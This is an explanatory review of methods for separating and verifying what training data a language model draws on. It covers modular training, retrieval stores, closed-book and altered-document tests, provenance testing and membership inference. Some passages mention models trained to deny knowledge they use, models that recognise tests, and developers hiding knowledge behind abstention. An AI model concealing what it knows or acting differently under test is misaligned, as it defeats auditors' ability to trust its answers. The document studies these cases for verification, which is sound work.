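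The trend is encouraging but less certain for the largest models, because the researchers trained only one model of each kind at 2 billion and 5 billion weights. They also changed how they accumulated updates for the largest GRAM model without adjusting the sampling rate, which probably inflated its virology score. The scores measure how well a model predicts text, so they don't directly show whether it could answer a dangerous question.

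### What switching off a GRAM module proves

In the 800-million-weight experiment, p_as was 0.5, so half of the virology batches updated the core. The auxiliary factor for virology was 3, so a typical paper would have appeared in about three batches. The chance that none of them updated the core is 0.5³, or one in eight. About seven in eight of the virology papers would therefore have changed the core weights, which remain after the developer switches off the virology module.

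The ablated model therefore approximates a filtered model on the measured text, but it isn't independent of the virology papers. A developer's claim that such a model draws only on the core data would be false on the provenance reading and almost certainly false on the counterfactual one. A claim that its loss on virology is close to a filtered model's would be much easier to defend.

Roland and colleagues chose this setting because it improves performance. What the core learns from a subject helps the whole model, but it cannot be switched off. In the experiment with children's stories, as p_as increased from 0 to 1 with p_cr fixed at 0.5, the score rose from 0.90 to 0.97 for general stories and from 0.88 to 1.04 for kept topics, but it also rose from 0.69 to 0.89 for removed topics. Measured after relearning, the score for removed topics rose from 0.78 to 0.97 over the same range, ending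 close to the baseline's score.

Setting p_as to 0 would stop the special subjects from updating the core directly. If p_cr stayed above 0, separation would still be approximate, because the core would sometimes train with a virology module switched on, and its updates would then depend on what that module had learned. With both at 0, the core would train on general text alone, and separation would be exact. In the experiment that varied p_cr and kept p_as at 0.3, the core trained with p_cr at 0 scored 0.98 by itself but only 0.87 with a module on.

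A developer that needs proof can already use adapters on a frozen core, an exact method with similar performance. The adapters closely matched filtering at every model size up to 5 billion weights. GRAM is a better choice when users need several modules at once or when the labels are incomplete.

The researchers tested incomplete labels on models with 400 million weights. They removed the labels from half of the training data, and the filtered model learned from all the unlabelled text. In GRAM, unlabelled text updated the core and every module. With all modules off, GRAM scored 0.60 on the removed subjects, where lower is better, compared with 0.85 for both filtering and adapters on a frozen core. On general text, GRAM scored slightly lower than filtering, at 0.96 against 0.99.

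That small difference in general ability can't explain such a large gap on the removed subjects. Absorption is the likely reason, though Roland and colleagues did not test it directly. They also had to make the modules much smaller to get this result, and they measured only the version with every module off. In this test, the method with the weaker formal guarantee removed much more of the knowledge, because the exact method's guarantee covered only labeled documents.

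### Moving knowledge out of an existing model

All of these methods control the data from the start, so they don't help a developer whose model has already learned the excluded material. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) applies gradient routing to already trained models of up to 32 billion parameters by freezing their weights and adding adapters. It targets unwanted behaviour that appears during further training, so the knowledge from pretraining stays in the frozen weights.

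Jin, Ma and colleagues (October 2026), in *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, try to move the pretrained knowledge itself. Their method, REX, works on existing mixture-of-experts models. In each layer, they find the eight experts used most for hazardous text relative to general text, add copies of them to the model, and weaken the originals. During further training, hazardous text updates only the copies, and general text updates only the original experts. The router learns to send hazardous text to the copies, which the developer then deletes.

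The table shows accuracy on the biology questions in WMDP, the benchmark of hazardous knowledge, where guessing scores 25%.

| Model | Original | Copies deleted | Copies deleted, then unlearning | Fine-tuned with copies attached, then deleted | Fine-tuned without the copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 | 83.2% | 62.9% | 32.4% | 42.8% | 63.0% |
| Intern-S2 | 83.4% | 64.3% | 29.6% | 55.0% | 64.6% |
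| Gemma 4 | 78.9% | 70.2% | 33.6% | 41.3% | 55.7% |

Deleting the copies alone left most of the knowledge in place, some of it in the original experts and some in parts that the method never changes, such as attention. The copies did contain relevant knowledge, because deleting the same number of randomly chosen original experts from Intern-S2 barely affected its score. But the researchers needed the unlearning method RMU to bring the scores close to chance.

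The last two columns show results after ordinary fine-tuning on 250 million tokens that excluded life-science material. Qwen3.5 scored 42.8% when the researchers reattached the copies during fine-tuning and then deleted them. A version treated only with standard RMU rose from 44.1% to 78.3% after the same fine-tuning. Reattaching the copies and then deleting them therefore helps a developer that finishes its own fine-tuning before releasing the model.

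Someone who downloads the public version doesn't have the copies to reattach, so their situation is closer to the one in the last column, where Qwen3.5 returned to 63.0%. REX still did better than unlearning alone, but the result only weakly supports a claim that the released model lacks the knowledge. Like unlearning, REX doesn't help a developer support a provenance claim.

### Overlap, labels and later training

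No module can cleanly separate knowledge that belongs to two subjects. Vaccine research and work on dangerous viruses share much of their biology, so a developer must either leave the shared part in the core or lose it when removing the module. When Jin and colleagues removed hazardous biology, ten biology and health subjects accounted for 57% to 75% of the drop in score on a general knowledge test, though they made up only 15% of the test. Separating the data exactly doesn't avoid this problem, because the core may have learned the same facts from other data.

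Labels usually apply to whole documents, so they fit some claims poorly. A textbook on farming may include a page on anthrax, and a general news site may quote a licensed article at length. Approximate methods can absorb some of this mislabelled text, but the evidence for absorption comes mainly from broad subjects with recognisable vocabulary. Like ablation, absorption is unlikely to separate licensed from unlicensed articles on the same disease.

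Later training can undo separation of either kind. Roland and colleagues did not test how GRAM responds to instruction tuning, and say that this tuning could strengthen or weaken the division. With an exact design, the developer can keep the guarantee by finishing all training of the core before adding any modules, then fine-tuning each module separately. If the developer instead fine-tunes the whole merged model on conversations, the core's updates will depend on every active module, even if the conversations contain nothing from the excluded data. A verifier would therefore need the records of both pretraining and fine-tuning.

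## Keeping facts in an outside document store

The medical vendor could also leave its licensed articles out of training and keep them in a searchable store. For each question, its software would find relevant passages and put them in the prompt. Developers call this retrieval, or retrieval-augmented generation. The vendor could then show a source beside each answer and withdraw an article by deleting it from the store. With an ordinary model, however, retrieval does little to support the isolation claim, because the weights still hold what the model learned from the web. Some researchers have therefore tried to build models that depend on the store for their facts.

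### How retrieval works

*From Crawled to Published* (Chen, Bilal and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual steps for answering questions with a document store. Software splits each document into passages and computes an embedding of each one. It also computes an embedding of the user's question, finds the passages with the most similar embeddings, and adds them to the prompt. The model then writes its answer from the whole prompt.

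Chen and colleagues propose that publishers label each passage with licence and provenance details that stay with the text. With these labels and a log of every prompt, the vendor could establish which articles the model received. The citations in an answer are weaker evidence of this. In a study Chen and colleagues mention, GPT-5 Thinking cited only about one in five of the web pages it opened. Even a correct citation doesn't show that the model needed the page, since it may have learned the answer in training.

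Gu, Jedidi and Lin (2026), in *NanoKnow*, found that knowledge in the weights still matters when the right passage is in the prompt. They used small models whose entire pretraining corpus is public, and checked whether that corpus contained the answer to each test question. On questions whose answers were in the corpus, a model with 2.2 billion weights got 25% right with no document and 50% right with a passage that contained the answer. Even when the prompt included such a passage, the models did better on these questions than on ones the corpus couldn't answer. Questions about facts that appear often on the web may be easier, so the weights may not account for the whole difference.

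When the document and the weights disagree, models sometimes follow one and sometimes the other, according to research reviewed in *Seeing through the Conflict* (2026). A verifier can't tell which one a model followed by inspecting a single component. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) describes earlier work in which some attention heads seemed to favour the document and others the model's memory, but the heads could swap roles when the degree of conflict changed slightly.

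### Asking without documents

The simplest test is to switch off retrieval and ask the same questions, which researchers call closed-book testing. Fang, Sun and colleagues (2025) tried this in *LastingBench*, using reading tests that supply long documents with each question. Without the documents, GPT-4o still gave the exact answer to 41% of the questions in HotpotQA and 27% in MuSiQue. If the vendor's model did as well with an empty store, a hospital could not assume that the model's answers came from the articles. Some correct answers would be lucky guesses, so the verifier should compare the score with that of a model that never trained on the relevant facts.

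A low score is much harder to interpret, because a model can hold knowledge and decline to state it. In *Knowledgeless Language Models*, Cohen, Lechtenbörger and colleagues (2026) describe one way to train a model to abstain. To stop it from guessing, they fine-tune it on half of a set of questions, test it on the other half, replace the correct answers to the questions it gets wrong with "I don't know the answer", and fine-tune it again. But a developer who instead replaced the answers to questions the model gets right would teach it to hide what it knows. Its closed-book score could fall almost to zero with the knowledge still in the weights. An instruction in the prompt can have a similar effect, as the experiments with pretend cutoff dates showed. To detect hidden knowledge, a verifier needs the methods used on unlearned models, such as comparing the probabilities of possible answers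 or running a relearning test.

### Altering the documents

A verifier can also change a document and see whether the answer changes. Suppose a licensed article says that Alexander Fleming discovered penicillin, and the verifier replaces his name with an invented one. If the model still answers "Fleming", the answer came from the model's weights.

*FIDES* (2026) describes how to build such tests. The researchers edit the words that contain the answer, check that the new passage clearly contradicts the old answer, and confirm that the model gives the old answer when it has no document. They exclude questions that fail this last check because the document then has no known conflict with the model's weights. The most common reason for rejecting a question, at 38%, was that the model didn't know the original answer well enough.

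Fang and colleagues rewrote key passages in existing tests, in one case changing a location from Dubai to Mars. DeepSeek-V3's score on HotpotQA fell by 30%. The strangeness of the new passages may explain part of the drop, but replacing the answers at random caused a smaller drop, which suggests that conflict with the model's knowledge also mattered.

Fang and colleagues got less clear results when they reversed the meaning of the questions and left the documents unchanged. Claude 3 Haiku still gave the original answer to 40% of the reversed HotpotQA questions, which they attribute to memory. But the original answer was still in the documents, so a model that misread the question could have found it there.

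Passing an altered-document test shows that a model follows a document that states an answer outright. The model may still use its weights when the documents don't contain the answer, which is probably the more common situation in a hospital. A developer can also train directly for the test. *Faithfulness-QA* (2026) is a dataset of altered documents made for training models to answer from the documents they are given, and a model trained this way may keep all its old knowledge. The rule for excluding questions also fails if a model has learned to decline closed-book questions, because the verifier will then discard every question about the model's hidden knowledge.

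### Masking names

Names often trigger recall, so a third approach is to remove them. Lu and Setiawan (2026), in *No Hindsight for LLM Fact-Checkers*, had Qwen3-14B classify 2,554 claims as true or false without any evidence, then repeated the test with placeholders for names, places and dates. Masking "Russia" and "COVID-19" changed the model's rating of the claim that Russia had developed a new vaccine against COVID-19 from certainly true to almost certainly false.

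Over the whole set, the share of true claims that the model accepted fell from 42% to 13%. A verifier who looked only at overall accuracy would have missed this effect, because accuracy fell only from 71.0% to 67.8%. Most of the claims were false, and the model now rejected more of them, which offset most of the loss on true claims. Answering "false" every time would have scored 67.9%.

Masking also removes information that anyone would need to check a claim. Lu and Setiawan therefore ran the same test on GPT-2 XL, whose training text ended in 2017 and so predates 97.5% of the claims. After masking, GPT-2 XL became more likely to answer "true", by about the same amount for true and false claims. Qwen's confidence fell about three times as much on true claims as on false ones, so a general drift towards "false" does not explain its result. Masking may have kept Qwen from using general knowledge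 of what is plausible, as well as knowledge of specific events. The distinction hardly matters for an isolation claim, because both kinds of knowledge came from pretraining.

The method misses knowledge that doesn't depend on names. Lu and Setiawan had to exclude 241 claims because their software found nothing to mask in them, and it would probably find nothing to mask in a sentence such as "insulin lowers blood sugar" either. A description can also identify someone whose name is masked. And if a model's answers don't reveal its stored knowledge even when the names are present, masking them won't lower its performance.

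### SILO

All three tests look for knowledge that an ordinary model already has. *SILO Language Models* (Min, Gururangan and colleagues, 2023) avoids much of this problem by controlling what goes into the weights. The researchers trained models with 1.3 billion weights on public-domain and openly licensed text, and put riskier text, such as copyrighted books and news, in a store that the model uses only when it runs.

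They compared two ways of using the store. One puts a retrieved passage in the prompt, as in ordinary retrieval. The other works one token at a time. The store has an entry for every token in its documents, along with a numerical summary of the text before it. When the model is about to write a token, the software finds the stored contexts most like the current one and uses the tokens that followed them to make its own prediction:

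p(token) = λ · p_weights(token) + (1 − λ) · p_store(token)

Here λ is a fixed number between 0 and 1. An auditor can see how much of each token's probability came from the store and which documents supplied it. In a test on the sixth Harry Potter novel, for example, SILO predicted "Azkaban" using a passage from the fourth.

The table shows perplexity, which is e raised to the average loss per token, so lower is better. Pythia is a model of about the same size, trained mostly on text without such permissive licences.

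| Text | SILO, no store | SILO, passage in prompt | SILO, token by token | Pythia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 20.3 | 19.4 | 14.5 | 9.1 |
| News | 23.3 | 16.8 | 8.0 | 12.0 |
| Copyrighted books | 19.3 | 18.6 | 17.4 | 12.6 |
| Clinical notes | 19.0 | 15.6 | 6.6 | 13.1 |
| Average of eight kinds | 19.0 | 16.9 | 12.0 | 11.3 |

The token-by-token store closed about 90% of the average gap with Pythia. The test conditions were favourable because the researchers built a separate store for each kind of text, using text from the same source as the test. Clinical notes from one collection presumably repeat many stock phrases, which would help explain the excellent score.

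Removing a work from the store ends that copy's influence on the model completely, since the weights never trained on it. Min and colleagues measured SILO's perplexity on each of the seven Harry Potter books, with the other six in the store and again with none of the seven. The average rose from 12.9 to 16.5, close to the 17.4 measured with no store. Removal covers only the listed copies, so a review that quotes the book could remain in the store.

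The vendor would instead put its licensed articles in the store and use a clean base model to read them. It could then defend a provenance claim that covers both the articles and the base model's training data, provided the licence labels were correct.

### Models that look facts up

Limited-memory language models learn from ordinary text but train differently on the facts in it. Zhao, Zalouk and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training Large Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge*, used another model to mark facts in 3 billion tokens of Wikipedia and copy them into a database of 54.6 million entries. In a sentence about Napoleon's birth, the date becomes the result of a database lookup. The training loss then leaves it out:

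loss = − sum over t not in M of log p(token t | earlier tokens)

M is the set of positions that hold the looked-up facts. Training therefore teaches the model to request the date but never directly rewards it for predicting the date. The model still reads the date during training, and if the marking software fails to mark the same fact elsewhere, the model learns it in the usual way.

*Co-LMLM* (Feldman, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) extended the method to free-form facts and general web text. Its model searches with its internal activity instead of a written query, so an auditor can't read the request but can read the result and trace it to a document. Both groups tested their models with the store switched off. The table compares these scores, in per cent, with those of ordinary models of the same size trained on the same text.

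| Model and test | Ordinary model | Store on | Store off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues, completing factual statements (T-REx) | 52.0 | 58.1 | 38.5 |
| Feldman and colleagues, completing factual statements (T-REx) | 46.3 | 47.4 | 27.4 |
| Feldman and colleagues, questions on obscure subjects (PopQA) | 16.2 | 46.5 | 13.5 |

Feldman and colleagues conclude from the drop between the last two columns that training moved factual knowledge out of the weights. For an isolation claim, it is better to compare with the ordinary model. On PopQA the difference is under three points, partly because an ordinary model this small knows few obscure facts. On T-REx the difference is much larger, but more than half of the ordinary model's score remains. Some of that may be guesswork, since in one item the model has to give the profession of an Indian man born in 1968, and the answer is "actor". Zhao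 and colleagues acknowledge that some knowledge stays in the weights.

Zhao and colleagues tested deletion on facts about invented authors. After they removed the relevant database entries, a statistical test could not distinguish the model from one that had never trained on those authors, and the model's other abilities did not suffer. As in the unlearning experiments on invented birthdays, though, these facts are an easy case because nothing else in the pretraining text mentions them.

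Neither design supports a provenance claim if the training text is excluded data, because the model still trains on the rest of every document. GPT-4o and Gemini 3.1 Pro also labelled the first examples of what counts as a fact, so models trained on excluded data influenced what the new models would memorise.

### Training on text without names

Cohen and colleagues used a more drastic method, replacing the names of people, places, organisations, products and so on with placeholders such as PERSON184 before pretraining. Each name kept the same placeholder within a document, so the text still showed who did what. They left dates and numbers in place. The software missed 10% to 13% of names.

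They then trained pairs of models from scratch with the same design and amount of data, one on the original text and one on the anonymised version. The results below are for models with 3 billion weights, trained on 2.5 billion tokens of Wikipedia and news and fine-tuned on each test's training questions. In LAMA, the model fills in missing facts, and in the other two tests it answers questions.

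| Test | Ordinary model | Knowledgeless model |
|---|---|---|
| LAMA, no documents | 40.3% | 3.8% |
| SQuAD, no documents | 39.7% | 1.9% |
| LAMA, with documents | 46.8% | 49.8% |
| SQuAD, with documents | 50.5% | 53.9% |
| Natural Questions, with documents | 22.1% | 26.9% |

The anonymised model was better at answering from documents, perhaps because it could not rely on memory during training. A smaller model trained on 20 billion tokens showed a similar pattern, and its closed-book LAMA score was 3.7%, compared with 33.8% for its ordinary counterpart.

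The closed-book scores probably make the weights seem to hold less knowledge than they do, because the researchers anonymised the test questions too. Without a document, a model has no way to work out where PERSON74 was born. If it answered with a new placeholder, the software would also have no real name to substitute. Cohen and colleagues list the same closed-book average, 2.9%, for a version tested without this masking, but they discuss only its results with documents, so it is unclear whether they reran the closed-book test. A verifier should insist on questions with real names, especially if customers receive the weights and can skip the masking step.

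The researchers also trained a probe to identify the person or thing under discussion from the network's internal activity. The probe was right 52.1% of the time for the knowledgeless model and 78.4% for the ordinary one. The knowledgeless model therefore encoded less information about particular names, but still a fair amount.

The vendor could not get the same effect by training its existing base model further on anonymised text. When Cohen and colleagues tried this, average closed-book accuracy fell only from 34.1% to 28.5%. This fits the other evidence that further training leaves most pretrained knowledge in place.

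### How far facts can be separated from skills

These methods remove facts about particular things much better than they remove general knowledge. Zhao and colleagues deliberately put the date and place of Napoleon's birth in the database, while the knowledge that he had a mother and was born somewhere stays in the weights. This general knowledge is useful in many contexts, and a model could hardly write sensible prose without it.

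Separating general knowledge from facts kept in the outside store is awkward in medicine. For example, doctors usually lower the dose of a drug cleared by the kidneys if a patient's kidneys are failing. This is general knowledge, so a limited-memory model would probably keep it in the weights, but a hospital would want to trace it to a reviewed article. Anonymising names would not remove it either. None of the categories that Cohen and colleagues masked covers diseases or symptoms, and only some drug names would count as products.

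Whether wording and reasoning count as drawing on excluded data depends on the claim. Under the content reading, the vendor's model may use phrasing learned from the web as long as it conveys no excluded information. Reasoning is harder to classify because a step in an argument can itself be a fact. One workable test is to write the step as a sentence and ask whether a medical reviewer would want a citation for it. Adding two doses together would count as a skill, but the rule about failing kidneys would need a citation. A verifier could then remove every article that supports the step from the store and check whether the model still uses that step.

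Moving facts out of the weights also makes a model less capable, though the evidence comes from small models. Min and colleagues attributed most of SILO's remaining performance gap to its weights, which predicted poorly on kinds of text that the training data lacked. Adding documents does not fully make up for that. The token-by-token store also made the model considerably slower. Feldman and colleagues' 360-million-weight model, trained on web text, matched GPT-4o mini on a difficult factual test, but most of its errors on PopQA came from fetching the wrong entry. Cohen and colleagues expect an ordinary model to do better than theirs when retrieval fails.

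A hospital might accept a somewhat weaker model in return for answers it can trace. If the vendor keeps its ordinary base model, it can still promise to give the model a relevant licensed passage for each question, but that promise is much narrower than its original one.

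## Testing a finished model for excluded data

A hospital that has the finished model but not its training record can refute an isolation claim much more easily than it can support one. If the model correctly answers a question about an old football tournament with the document store and any web search switched off, that one answer can refute the vendor's claim, unless the model guessed. If the model answers none of a thousand such questions correctly, the hospital learns only that leaks are uncommon among questions of that kind.

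### What a thousand clean answers show

Suppose that a fraction p of all questions of some kind would produce a leak. If a verifier draws n of them independently, the probability of seeing no leak at all is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest leak rate that is still plausible at 95% confidence is the solution to

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

For n = 1,000 this gives p ≈ 0.003, or 0.3%. (The bound is roughly 3/n.) A hospital that asked the model 100,000 such questions a year could therefore still get about 300 leaks. Lowering the bound to one in a million would take about 3 million clean answers.

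The real bound is often looser. A thousand rewordings of 50 questions provide little more evidence than 50 independent questions, which give a bound of 5.8%. If the graders notice only half of the leaks, a bound of 0.3% becomes 0.6%. The bound also applies only to the kinds of questions the verifier sampled. Clean answers about football don't limit the leak rate for drug interactions, and someone trying to extract excluded information will not choose questions at random.

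A model can also use a fact that it denies having. Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, trained models to do this. One gave health and lifestyle advice suited to a female user but, when asked directly, replied that it had no information about the user's gender. The most effective way to expose such secrets was to write the beginning of the model's reply, such as "My secret is:", and let the model continue. This needs no access to the weights, though some services don't allow it. A verifier should therefore use both direct questions and tasks that a model would do differently if it had the excluded knowledge. Some recent models also recognise tests, which makes it harder still to interpret answers that show no sign of excluded knowledge.

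To refute the claim, the verifier should ask for names, dates or figures with many plausible values, because a model can correctly guess the answer to a yes-or-no question half the time. The verifier should also search the approved data for each answer, which is easy with the vendor's 50 million tokens.

### Identifying the base model

A verifier can sometimes refute a claim without finding any leaked fact. If a developer says that it trained its model from scratch on licensed text, but the model is a fine-tuned copy of Llama, the claim is false. A verifier who has the weights can usually check this easily by comparing them with Llama's. Several groups have tried to detect such copying using only queries to the model.

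In an early attempt, Foley, Rawat and colleagues (2023), in *Matching Pairs*, correctly traced eight of ten fine-tuned models to their base models. Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025), in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, tested whether a suspect model's outputs resembled a possible parent's more than unrelated models' outputs resembled each other. On two benchmarks with over 600 models in total, 90% to 95% of the models that the test labelled as derived were in fact derived, and the test found 80% to 90% of all derived models. A match is strong enough evidence to justify demanding the weights or an explanation. The lack of a match is weaker evidence, because the test misses some derived models and checks only the parents that the verifier chose to include.

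Two models can produce similar outputs without sharing weights. *TokenPrint* (2026) compares the tokens that two models favour on 250 factual prompts. Fine-tuned models with the same base had an average similarity of 0.39, and models with no known connection 0.22, but models trained independently on identical data scored 0.48. When the researchers looked for the base models of five distilled versions of DeepSeek's R1, the true base ranked first once and second four times, an average rank of 1.8. Confusing shared data with shared weights matters less for an isolation claim than in a dispute over who copied whose model, because training on the same web text as Llama would contradict the claim just as starting from Llama would.

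Fine-tuning can also change the wording that some of these methods rely on. *Stemma* (2026) tries to avoid this by sorting each output into one of a fixed set of decisions, and reports more consistent results than earlier methods across different kinds of adaptation.

The strongest statistical evidence comes from the order of the training data. Language models tend to retain text from late in training better than earlier text. If a developer shuffled its data at random, an independently trained model should not show this pattern for that order. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) tests for the pattern. For all but six of more than 40 fine-tuned versions of Pythia and OLMo, two families of open models, the probability of such a strong pattern arising by chance was at most one in 100 million. The test needs the base model's training data in order. Many companies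 will not publish that, but a company could disclose the order of its Wikipedia articles alone.

The hospital needs none of these tests if the medical vendor openly names its base model.

### How membership inference works

A publisher usually has a narrower question than the hospital, namely whether a model trained on one particular text. Membership inference tries to answer it from the model's probabilities:

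1. The verifier runs the text d through the model M and records the probability of each token.
2. It averages the logarithms of these probabilities over the T tokens: L_M(d) = (1/T) · sum of log p(token | earlier tokens).
3. Some texts are easy for any model to predict. To correct for this, the verifier subtracts the same average for a reference model that did not train on d.
4. It calculates the same score for texts that it knows were not in the training data, and sets a threshold that only 1% of them exceed.
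5. If d scores above the threshold, the verifier concludes that the model trained on it.

Some variants use no reference model. They look only at the least probable tokens, or compare the score with how well ordinary software can compress the text. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Membership Inference with Simple N-Gram Coverage* (2025) has the model continue the opening of a text several times and measures how much the results overlap with the real continuation, which requires no probabilities.

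Researchers often summarise a test by its AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen member (a text from the training data) scores higher than a randomly chosen non-member. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect test gives 1. An accusation about a single text needs a stricter measure, such as the share of members the test detects when it wrongly flags only 1% of non-members.

### Why a high score doesn't prove use

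Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained*, argue that step 4 cannot work for a large commercial model. The false-positive rate that matters is

Pr[the score of x is above the threshold | the model trained on the same data without x]

Here x is the disputed text, and the probability is over the random choices made in training. Estimating it would require training the model many times without x. Outsiders don't know the rest of the data or the training method, and even the developer could hardly afford the computing.

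Testing other texts on the one existing model can give the wrong false-positive rate for a text x. Suppose half of the models trained without x would score it highly by chance, but all of them would give the comparison texts low scores. The comparison would then suggest a false-positive rate of zero when the real rate is 50%.

The comparison texts usually also differ from x. If they come from after the model's training cutoff, they mention newer events, and the model may predict them less accurately for that reason alone. Choosing texts from just before and just after the cutoff reduces this difference, but then the test covers only a few weeks of publications, which the developer may never have collected.

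An author could instead compare the probabilities a model assigns to a published text and to unpublished drafts. Zhang and colleagues object that publishing a book changes the rest of the web. In their hypothetical, J.K. Rowling picks her hero's name at random and might equally have chosen "Leo Osborne". A model that never trained on the published novels would still assign "Harry Potter" a higher probability, because it learned the name from reviews, fan sites and Wikipedia.

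The objection that a model may have learned about a book from another source is strong against a novelist's accusation, but it does little to help a vendor that claims its model draws only on approved data. If the approved data consists of medical articles and the model can recount the plot of *Harry Potter*, the claim is false whether the model learned the plot from the novel or from Wikipedia, so the hospital doesn't need to identify the document.

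### Canaries, watermarks and extraction

Zhang and colleagues name three kinds of evidence that avoid the problem.

A canary is a random string that the owner hides in a text before publishing it. Suppose a newspaper adds a random nine-digit number to an article, in a part of the page that people don't see. It later has the model score every possible number. If the model did not train on the article, the real number is equally likely to land anywhere in the ranking, so

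false-positive rate ≤ k / |X|

where X is the set of possible numbers and k is the rank that the newspaper will accept as proof. With a billion numbers and k = 1,000, the rate is at most one in a million, and nobody has to retrain anything. The bound holds only if the owner really chose the number at random and nobody else copied it.

A watermark spreads the random choice through the text. A secret key divides the vocabulary into "green" and "red" words, and the owner's software slightly favours green ones as it writes or rewrites the text. A model that trains on enough of this text will also favour green words. Zhang and colleagues cite work that detected this when only 5% of the training text was watermarked.

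The third kind is verbatim extraction, in which the model reproduces a long passage from a short prompt. The false-positive rate is roughly the number of prompts tried divided by the number of plausible continuations. If a 50-token passage had only two plausible choices at each token, there would be about 10¹⁵ continuations, so the probability of a chance match in 1,000 prompts would be about one in a trillion. This estimate assumes that all continuations are equally likely, which isn't true of a famous slogan or a list of consecutive numbers, so reproducing one of those proves nothing.

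Extraction shows that the model learned the passage, but it may not have learned it from the document in dispute. *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* (2025) reports that a model may complete a text exactly even when the text was not in its training data under a strict definition based on overlapping strings of tokens. A failed extraction attempt is also weak evidence that a text was excluded. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025) tested 14 models on 200 books from Books3, the collection at issue in the Adobe case, and found that most of the models had not memorised most of the books, either in whole or in part.

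### Results in 2025 and 2026

Membership inference has performed poorly on large models. Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024), in *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, found that it barely beat guessing in most settings. They attributed this to the size of the datasets, the small number of passes through them, and the lack of a clear boundary between texts inside and outside them. Hayes, Shumailov and Cooper (2025), in *Exploring the limits of strong membership inference attacks on large language models*, used a stronger method that requires training many reference models. It beat guessing, but its AUC stayed below 0.7 in practical settings. *CheckMIABench* (2026) used a carefully balanced benchmark and found no method with an AUC significantly above 0.5 for Pythia models of up to 2.8 billion weights.

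These results left open whether training on a text once leaves too faint a trace to detect or the tests just fail to find it. Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) measured the trace directly in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*. They repeated the last 50 billion tokens of pretraining for OLMo 2 1B, a model whose data and settings are public. They paired 7,814 documents with others of similar subject, length and difficulty, and added one of each pair, chosen by coin flip, to the training data. The official model had trained on the same data in the same order without the added documents, so it served as an almost perfect reference.

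One exposure to a new document made each of its tokens about 2% more probable. The effect was clear on average, and the inserted document gained more than its partner in 85.4% of pairs. But with a single threshold for all subjects and a false-positive rate of 1%, the test detected only 3.8% of the inserted documents. A refined score raised this to 8.8%. No method without a reference model detected more than 1.6%.

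Most of the documents that the test flags may be false positives. Suppose an auditor screens 100,000 documents, of which 200 were in the training data. At these rates, the test would correctly flag about eight documents and wrongly flag about 1,000.

Repetition makes detection easier. For scientific papers, the test detected 6% after one exposure, 41% after four and 79% after eight, though the results for four and eight exposures are each based on only about 100 pairs. After further training on conversations and mathematics with the developer's own recipe, 89% of the average effect of a single exposure remained. That fits the earlier evidence that fine-tuning seldom erases the effects of earlier training.

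*Detectable Only Where It Is Confounded* (Nik Khah, 2026) seems to contradict the finding about repetition. Nik Khah counted exactly how often sentences from six classic novels occur in the public training data of OLMo-2. For the 1-billion-weight model, a simple test had an AUC of 0.66 for sentences with one to nine copies and 0.57 for those with 100 to 999. The AUC rose to 0.83 for famous lines, which had a median of about 1,200 copies, but famous lines have also shaped much other text, so the number of copies alone may not explain the rise. The two experiments probably differ because Banaei and colleagues tested long documents from the last stage of training against an ideal reference, while Nik Khah tested single sentences without one.

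Nik Khah also found that the choice of comparison sentences can make a test look better than it is. With the same model and the same famous lines, the AUC rose from 0.83 to 0.94 when the comparison sentences were newly written prose instead of lightly edited versions of the famous lines.

Near-copies cause another problem that is directly relevant to licensed data. In *Near-Duplicate Families Break Exact-Record Membership Inference*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied news articles that several websites had published in slightly different versions. They fine-tuned a Pythia model on one version of each article and tested whether it had trained on another. With a threshold meant to give 1% false positives, the test wrongly identified 99.7% of the absent versions as training data. Articles with no near-copies did not cause this problem. The test was still good at detecting whether the model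 had trained on some version of an article, with an AUC of 0.98.

A test for excluded data has to use texts that have no near-copies in the approved data. Suppose a developer licenses a news agency's report, and a newspaper that has not given permission prints almost the same report. A positive result for the newspaper's version would be no evidence against the developer.

A dishonest developer can also interfere with these tests. *What Really is a Member?* (Mangaokar, Hooda and colleagues, 2025) shows that someone who controls the training data can tamper with it so that existing tests perform much worse than random guessing. An accused developer might also forge a different dataset that would account for the same model.

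### Testing a whole collection

Combining the faint traces in single documents makes training on a collection easier to detect. In the experiment by Banaei and colleagues, the test needed 13 matched pairs to detect such training 80% of the time, with a 5% chance of a false alarm. It needed 14 pairs with a reference model from another official run on the same data in a different order, and 87 with the public checkpoint from before the last stage, which is all that most outsiders would have.

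These numbers depend on a fair comparison. When the researchers compared posts from a question-and-answer site with 13 scientific papers that the model had never trained on, the test wrongly reported that the model had trained on the papers more than 99.9% of the time. The model had trained on other scientific papers, so it assigned a higher probability to all such papers. Adding more documents doesn't remove this kind of error.

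*Hey, That's My Data!* (Xiong, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents CatShift, a test for services that return only text. The data owner fine-tunes the model on part of their collection, then checks how much its completions of the rest have changed. The change tends to be larger if the model had already trained on the collection, perhaps because fine-tuning revives old knowledge. On the 22 parts of a public corpus, CatShift had an AUC of 0.979 for a small Pythia model. With GPT-3.5, it clearly separated books that the model was believed to have trained on (p = 0.00006) from newer ones (p = 0.71), though the age of the books may explain some of the difference. The owner also needs similar texts that the model has certainly never trained on.

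### Planting marks before training

Testing can be much more reliable if someone controls the data in advance. *Data Provenance Auditing of Fine-Tuned Large Language Models with a Text-Preserving Technique*, from the 2026 ICML conference, describes a way to hide marks in documents as invisible characters. Each mark has a cue and a reply. The auditor later prompts the model with the cue, checks whether it produces the reply, and ranks the result against results for marks that the auditor generated but never published. With marks in 40 documents, 4% of the collection, the test detected 96.7% of the models that had trained on them and wrongly flagged none. The method is for fine-tuning data, and there is no reason to expect the same rates for 40 documents among trillions of tokens of pretraining text. A developer could presumably remove the marks by deleting all invisible characters.

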